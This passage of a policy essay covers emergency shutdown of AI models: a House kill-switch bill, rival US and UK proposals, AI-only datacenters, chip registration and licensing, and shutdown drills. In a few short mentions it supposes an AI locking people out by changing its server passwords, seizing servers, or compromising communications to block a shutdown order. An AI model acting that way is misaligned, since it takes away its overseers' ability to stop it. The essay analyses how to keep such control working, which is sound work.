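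**Testing and enforcement.** The company would have to maintain the ability to shut down its model. After an order, it would have to preserve the weights and activity records and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, remote measurements or an inspection. The bill does not require a practice shutdown before an emergency, although CISA might add one to its rules. Without a test, a shutdown could miss a cloud region or an autoscaler could restart the model, and the people relying on the shutdown would discover the problem only during an emergency.

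A company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from the model would owe that entire amount after 25 days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that much would depend on CISA, which would decide which companies, models and incidents the requirements cover.

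If the Secretary issued an order at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and would have to obey in the meantime. If it asked at the last moment, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

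This arrangement puts speed first, which is right if the danger is real. But a mistaken order would also harm people outside the case, and only the company that receives the order has an explicit right to appeal. A hospital that lost its note-drafting tool would have to rely on the developer to argue on its behalf. The bill also sets no expiration date for orders.

### Criticism, and the other American proposals

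*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, criticizes lawmakers for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified.

The House bill is fairly clear on the first question, because it names the official who decides and the companies that must obey. It is weaker on the other two. "Shut down such technology" could mean closing a website, stopping every replica or deleting a service from several clouds, which would affect customers very differently. The triggers are clear about deaths and damage but vague about concealment and unintended goals. CISA could settle some of this in its rules, and Lieu's supporters might reasonably prefer that to fixing technical details in a statute. But companies and hospitals would not know what to prepare for until the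 rules were written.

Some critics also object to having a switch at all. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A requirement to maintain a switch would help little if the switch depended on those passwords. A kill switch could also attract hackers, because anyone who captured it could disable a model that thousands of organisations use. These are good reasons to keep the controls separate from the systems the AI can reach, but not strong reasons to have no controls, because developers already have ways to turn off their models, with or without a law.

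Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would have required companies to build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology.

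The objection blocked the shortcut. Kennedy could still seek an ordinary vote, but the prospects were already poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate AI proposals. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to pass AI legislation before the November elections was essentially gone.

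Feldgoise and colleagues list three more efforts to require kill switches, which are Senate bill 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order issued by California Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September 2026. Newsom's order was intended to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, and recommendations followed in November. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order but normally needs a statute to compel a private company to switch off a model, so an enforceable duty in California could take some time.

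If several states passed their own shutdown laws, a developer might receive conflicting orders about one model. A state could order the developer to stop serving the model locally while federal officials wanted the model to keep running for hospitals elsewhere. The developer could block users in that state, but it might not be able to tell exactly where all its users were.

### When the model runs in another country

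The British government rejected proposals for a national AI shutdown power in September 2026. One argument against such a power is that it would do little if the models run abroad. A person in Manchester may be using a chatbot that runs on servers in Virginia. Switching off British datacenters would not stop that chatbot, but it could interrupt British banks and hospitals that share the datacenters.

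The argument is strongest against a power to shut down buildings. An order to a company can have a wider effect, because a developer can stop the copies of its model that it controls in any country, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Britain might be able to demand the same of a foreign developer with British offices or customers, but the developer might refuse if its own government pressed it to keep the model running. The British government could then try to block the model's service at the network level, which would cut off most British users but leave the model running.

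A domestic power would also be useful if a firm ran a dangerous, adapted copy of a model on a few leased servers in London, because the developer in California might have no way to stop it. A power to order the building's owner to disconnect the servers' racks would then be far more useful than a foreign government's power over the developer, and less disruptive than a power that covered only whole sites.

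The United States has the same difficulty in reverse, because some computing is outside its jurisdiction. Colgan and colleagues list this among the reasons that cutting grid power could fail. The House bill would let officials investigate abroad where the law allowed it, but would give them no authority over a foreign datacenter.

If a model had copies in several countries, their governments would have to work together to shut it down. Gruetzemacher recommends agreeing in advance on procedures for simultaneous shutdowns, and participants in all four RAND exercises wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. Governments could also use such a channel to discuss bystanders. If one government asked another to shut down a datacenter, the second would need to say which hospitals had systems there, and both would need to agree on how long those hospitals had to move them.

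## Would separate, controllable AI datacenters solve the problem?

An official could order a datacenter shut down with far less worry if it held only AI. Scher and Thiergart make this point in their list of ways to check compliance with an AI treaty. Chips without power cannot train a forbidden model, so an operator could prove compliance by disconnecting a site from the grid and its backup supply. But if the site also does important non-AI computing, disconnecting it harms people who have nothing to do with the AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against mixed facilities.

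Stopping an AI often doesn't require cutting power to a whole site, although the argument assumes it does. A cooperative provider can stop a job or block an account, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June without cutting power to a datacenter. Cutting a site's power matters mainly in cases that may be rare but are the most dangerous, when the owner no longer trusts the control software or cannot tell which machines are running the AI.

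Another assumption is that the AI is all in one place. This is reasonable for a training run on its own campus, but a deployed model might have replicas in 20 regions. Moving them into AI-only buildings would avoid disrupting other services during a shutdown, though the operator would still have to shut down all 20 buildings.

Separating AI from other computing also would not separate critical services from dispensable ones. Scher and Thiergart use the American export-control definition of an AI chip, which depends on performance and on whether the maker markets the chip for datacenters. If a bank used such chips to screen card payments for fraud, a strict rule would require it to move its fraud model into an AI building, where a shutdown aimed at a chatbot could also stop the fraud screening. An online game that runs on ordinary processors could stay in the same building as a hospital's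 records.

### AI-only sites

To create an AI-only site, a company moves its accelerators, and the storage and ordinary processors that support them, into buildings that host nothing else. In an emergency, the operator cuts the site's outside links, lowers its power demand in stages, and disconnects the UPS outputs so that neither batteries nor generators can power the chips.

Putting AI in its own datacenters separates the site layer, and the network layer too if no one else uses the outside links. It does not automatically separate software services. Staff at an AI campus might sign in through the same identity service as a cloud provider's ordinary customers, and those customers might keep backups on the campus. The owner would have to look for dependencies in both directions.

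When several AI companies share a site, cutting its power to stop one company's model would also stop the others' models. Avoiding this would require the operator to be able to halt individual jobs. Scher and Thiergart want countries to concentrate AI chips in fewer places, partly because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, but they point out that many companies could still own or rent the chips.

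The largest training clusters are already close to being separate, controllable datacenters. Inference is further from this design. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated readiness to concentrate AI computing in declared datacenters as only medium, meaning it still needed significant work. New sites may wait years for a grid connection, and converting old ones means moving other work out first, as Meta did.

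### A separate hall in a shared building

A cheaper design keeps AI in the same building as other services but puts it in a separate hall with its own UPS units, generators, network switches and outside links. The AI also has its own control plane and identity service, so that shutting these down does not lock a hospital out of its records. To stop everything in the hall, the operator blocks its outside links and opens its breakers, while the rest of the building keeps running.

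This separates the two halls at the network and software layers, and it separates their power supplies, the most important part of the site layer. The halls would probably still share a grid connection, staff and some cooling equipment, so a fire or a chiller failure could stop both.

Separate halls need more spare equipment. Suppose a building needs 10 megawatts of UPS capacity, supplied by 2.5-megawatt units, plus one spare unit. A single shared system needs five units. If the owner divides the building into two 5-megawatt halls, each hall needs two units and a spare, which brings the building's total to six. That is 20 percent more UPS equipment, before counting the extra switches and generators.

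This design uses only ordinary datacenter equipment, so an owner could start building a separate AI hall now. But the separation might not hold. If the hall's control plane needs the main region's DNS service to start, a fault in the main region could still disable the hall. To check, the owner would need to disconnect the hall in a test and see what stopped working on each side.

### Unplugging only the AI chips

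Scher and Thiergart also describe a narrower option, unplugging particular AI chips or servers and leaving the rest of the datacenter running. Inspectors could confirm this in person or through cameras. AI chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so a video of the chips stacked on a table could be enough evidence.

Inspectors might not need to enter the building. If the AI chips use much more power or cooling than the other machines, a meter outside could show that they were off. For example, if a 20-megawatt facility shuts off AI chips that use 12 megawatts, its demand should fall to about 8 megawatts and stay there. But a single eight-GPU server draws only about 10 kilowatts, or 0.05 percent of the 20-megawatt total, so an outside meter would almost certainly not detect one left running.

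Unplugging servers is better for keeping them off than for stopping them quickly. If 20 workers each need three minutes per server, they would take 25 hours to unplug 10,000 servers. The operator could switch the servers off remotely first, then unplug them so that no software could turn them back on.

Unplugging only certain chips makes separate buildings less necessary, if someone knows which chips to unplug. If the dangerous model shares the facility with other models and nobody can tell which servers run it, the operator might have to unplug all the AI chips, including those that run a bank's fraud detection model.

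### Registering and tracking chips

A register would help officials find those chips. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity, and every sale would add the new owner and location. Owners would declare the datacenters where they keep AI chips, and inspectors would visit to check. Cameras and guarded exits could show whether chips left between visits.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If they check them at random:

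*Chance of noticing a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>number checked</sup>*

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 randomly chosen chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

Inspectors could also look for undeclared chips by comparing a site's expected power use with its actual use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a site with 10,000 of them should draw about 13 megawatts. If it draws 15, the extra 2 megawatts could be powering 1,500 hidden GPUs. In a mixed facility, they could also be powering a bank's servers, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the method works poorly there. Easier inspection is therefore another reason to prefer AI-only sites, even if nobody ever has to cut their power.

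Chips could also report their own locations. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*Greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 kilometres ÷ 2*

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. But the smuggler could extract the secret key and put it in another machine close to the server. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. GPS would be even less reliable because it is easy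 to fake, and it would require an antenna on each chip.

The technique may show which country a chip is in, but it cannot distinguish an AI hall from the hospital's hall next door. In an emergency, officials could use registration records to find out which sites have AI chips and whom to call, but registration does not separate any of the five layers or stop anything by itself.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments and inspecting datacenters, but they gave a low readiness rating to tracking chips through their own hardware. Older chips are the hardest to register. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions were already in use with no central record of them, while new advanced chips came from fewer than 20 factories.

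### Controls on the chip itself

An operating licence would let a chip run only for a set time or a set number of operations. A regulator would issue a file containing the chip's identity and the licence's expiry date, signed with the regulator's key. The chip would check the signature and stop when the licence ran out. It would not need an internet connection, because someone could bring the new licence on a physical drive. The regulator could make renewal depend on conditions, such as a report on what the chip had been doing.

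Shorter licences allow a faster shutdown but make services less reliable. Suppose every chip has a 30-day licence, with the expiry dates spread evenly. If the regulator stops issuing renewals, about a thirtieth of the chips stop each day, and the last one runs for almost a month. With one-hour licences, every chip would stop within an hour. But a fault that disabled the licensing service for an hour would also stop every chip, including those running the bank's fraud model.

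Remote disabling could be faster because the chip would stop on receiving a signed command. But if the AI or its owner cuts the network connection, the command can't reach the chip and the chip keeps running, whereas a licensed chip would eventually stop.

Either control could halt a single chip, which is more precise than cutting power at a circuit breaker. But a licence applies to a chip rather than to the model running on it, so the regulator would still need an accurate list of the chips running the dangerous system. A more precise version would allow a chip to run only workloads the regulator had approved in advance. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years to develop, and warned that the regulator might need to see much of a developer's code.

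Some of these controls could work on existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that licences delivered through firmware updates would take one to three years to develop, but thought the licences were very unlikely to be secure against a government with physical access to the chips. They were more hopeful about putting a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expected this to take one to two years to develop, and about another year to make and fit the enclosures. A false trigger would be expensive because it would destroy a working chip.

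Those estimates assumed strong political support, and most were made with low confidence. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues still rated controls built into hardware as low in readiness, which in their scheme means that no functional prototype exists. An emergency halt may need less security than a treaty does, because the chips' owner will often want the halt to work. It would still have to withstand an AI that had gained control of the server.

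| Design | Layers it separates | Smallest thing it can stop | Readiness in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only site | Site, and sometimes network | The site, if software controls fail | In use for the largest training clusters | New sites and grid connections |
| Separate hall | Power, network and software services | The hall | Standard equipment, but needs testing | Duplicate equipment |
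| Registration and tracking | None | Nothing by itself | Possible now with inspections; chip-based tracking is less secure | Inspections and paperwork |
| Licence or remote disabling | Control at the level of the chip | One chip | Mostly proposals | New hardware and new security risks |

None of the four separates the fifth layer, the model itself.

### What chipmakers and governments want

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a switch in the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber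 did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. CSIS warns that American chips with built-in enforcement could drive buyers to suppliers in countries such as France or Israel, even if those suppliers' technology is no better.

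The industry's position on location tracking is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across datacenters and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Tracking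 seems feasible for cooperative customers, but this is little evidence that it would catch a smuggler.

Security specialists are divided over adding security and governance features to AI chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to the bill on security grounds. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that lawful companies would bear most of the burden, including reports of false alarms, while smugglers would keep using their existing resale networks. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (2024) proposed exempting chips with these features from new export restrictions to reward companies for adding them.

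The objection about smugglers is weaker against an emergency register than against an export control, because the datacenters most likely to house both AI and a hospital's records belong to lawful companies, which officials would want to reach quickly. The objection about new vulnerabilities applies fully to the register, especially if the same mechanism can turn chips off.

In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had approved the proposed law, the Chip Security Act, as a way to stop advanced chips from reaching the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December, the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill,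 which Congress was on track to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) may do little to help anyone shut down an American datacenter, even if it passes. As introduced, it applied to advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so its tracking rules would not cover a datacenter in Memphis. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which might help officials find an AI running in another country, but the bill did not create a power to turn chips off.

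It did require the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The study would take up to a year, and the department would then have up to two years to require any mechanism it chose. On that schedule, a law enacted in December 2026 might not lead to such a requirement until the end of 2029. A later version, which Foster discussed in November, would allow inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the department a year to write the final rule.

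### Objections to separating and controlling AI

The most obvious objection is that separate datacenters would cost more. Google's Borg estimate measured the savings from sharing machines, whereas the main waste from separate buildings is unused power and cooling capacity. In a hypothetical case, banks need 20 megawatts by day and 12 at night, while AI needs 12 by day and 20 at night, when it runs batch jobs. One shared building needs 32 megawatts of capacity, while two separate buildings need 20 each, or 25 percent more in total.

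A company could avoid much of this cost by separating AI only when it builds or refits a site. Large training clusters often need new buildings anyway. A separate site would be harder to justify for a hospital that owns four GPUs.

Moving AI models to a remote campus would slow some services noticeably more than others. If an app has to call a model 20 times in a row to assemble a page, and each trip to the campus adds 50 milliseconds, the page takes an extra second to appear. A chatbot user who makes one call would hardly notice the delay. The app's model could stay near the rest of its software, in a separate hall, while the chatbot's model could move to the remote campus.

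Concentrating AI in a few datacenters also means an attacker can disable more of it with fewer strikes. The strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacenters showed that a cloud region can lose two availability zones at once, and a country with three large AI campuses might lose much of its AI capacity in a day. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping checkpoints and some replicas elsewhere, though each extra location is another place to secure and, in an emergency, to shut down.

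However, the danger of attack is also a good reason to keep hospital computer systems out of AI datacenters. Barnett and colleagues describe *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which countries would threaten to sabotage one another's most destabilising AI projects. If governments came to see AI datacenters as legitimate targets, any bank or hospital systems housed there would be at risk even if no one ordered a shutdown.

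A central switch could also be abused. A government could use it to silence a company it disliked, and an intruder who stole the signing key could stop thousands of chips at once. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, although extreme concentration of power is one of the dangers they want to prevent.

The usual safeguard is to divide control, for example by requiring signatures from three of five independent officials. One stolen key would then not be enough to issue a shutdown order, but an order would take longer, and an AI that kept three officials from communicating could block it. Local breakers without remote control avoid the problem of stolen keys because nobody can open them from a distance, and one person's misuse of a breaker affects only one site. Separate power circuits therefore seem a safer investment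 than a national switch for every chip.

Small models may fall outside all of these arrangements. Scher and Thiergart suggest that datacenters drawing more than 1 megawatt, roughly enough for 1,000 H100s, might have to register. A site just below that limit could run about 125 copies of Llama 3 405B, at eight GPUs each. A register of individual chips would miss fewer models, but it probably wouldn't cover the gaming GPUs that can run smaller ones. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful, but they rate the idea's readiness as low. Separate datacenters can limit the harm from stopping large systems, but they cannot replace securing the weights of dangerous models.

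The hardest objection to answer is that critical services may depend on the AI model itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that shutting off all AI computing could be very damaging if AI is contributing to critical services. A hospital that uses a model in an AI-only building loses access to the model when the building loses power, just as it would if the model ran in the same building as the patient records.

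A partial solution is to stop training while leaving inference running. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. To train one large model together, the groups would have to exchange the changes they calculate to its weights. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange would be 810 gigabytes and take about 1 hour and 48 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. An ordinary training run needs an exchange every few seconds or minutes. A chatbot's written answer is only a few kilobytes, so it would pass through at once.

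The owner could impose such limits with existing network equipment, and inspectors could check them with cameras. But newer training methods that exchange data less often could make the limits less effective, and tight limits might also block models that produce video. The limits don't help if the deployed model itself has to be stopped. In that case, the hospital needs another model or a way to work without one.

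### Measures that need no new buildings

An owner can get part of the benefit of a separate hall by grouping AI nodes on their own circuits. In the earlier example of a 10,000-node facility, grouping reduced the number of non-AI nodes that lost power from about 5,900 to none. Staff could make the change gradually by putting new AI servers, including replacements for older ones, on AI-only circuits and network switches. A deployed model's replicas should be in at least two such groups, so that one electrical fault doesn't stop them all.

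A dependency map lists what each service needs in order to work, including its power circuits, network links, sign-in service, storage and AI models. It lets an operator look up the consequences of a halt before ordering it. Part of one for the hospital and chatbot described earlier might look like this:

| What the operator stops | Patient records | Note-drafting tool | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
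| The AI circuits in one building | Keep working | Slows or stops | Loses the replicas there |
| The region's sign-in service | Staff may be locked out | Staff may be locked out | May keep running for a time |
| The model, everywhere | Keep working | Stops, unless it has another model | Stops |

The owner cannot complete the map alone, because a colocation company may know which tenant uses a circuit but not that the tenant's software supports an ambulance service. The company could ask tenants to declare critical systems in their contracts and update the list every few months. South Korean officials needed almost two weeks to count the systems that had stopped in their own datacenter, so leaving this work until an emergency would be unwise.

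For each site, the developer, cloud provider, building owner and grid operator could agree on a contact who is available at any hour, and a deputy. They would also need a way to recognise a genuine shutdown order if an AI had compromised their email or phones, such as a code on paper or a call back to a number they had exchanged in person. The lease could specify when the building owner may disconnect a tenant's racks, which would avoid a legal dispute during the emergency.

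None of this can be relied on until someone has tested it. A first drill might stop one replica of a harmless test model, then every replica in a region. Later drills could isolate an AI node and cut power to an AI circuit, once the hospital has agreed and its standby system is ready. Staff should record how long each step takes, which other services fail, and whether the model restarts.
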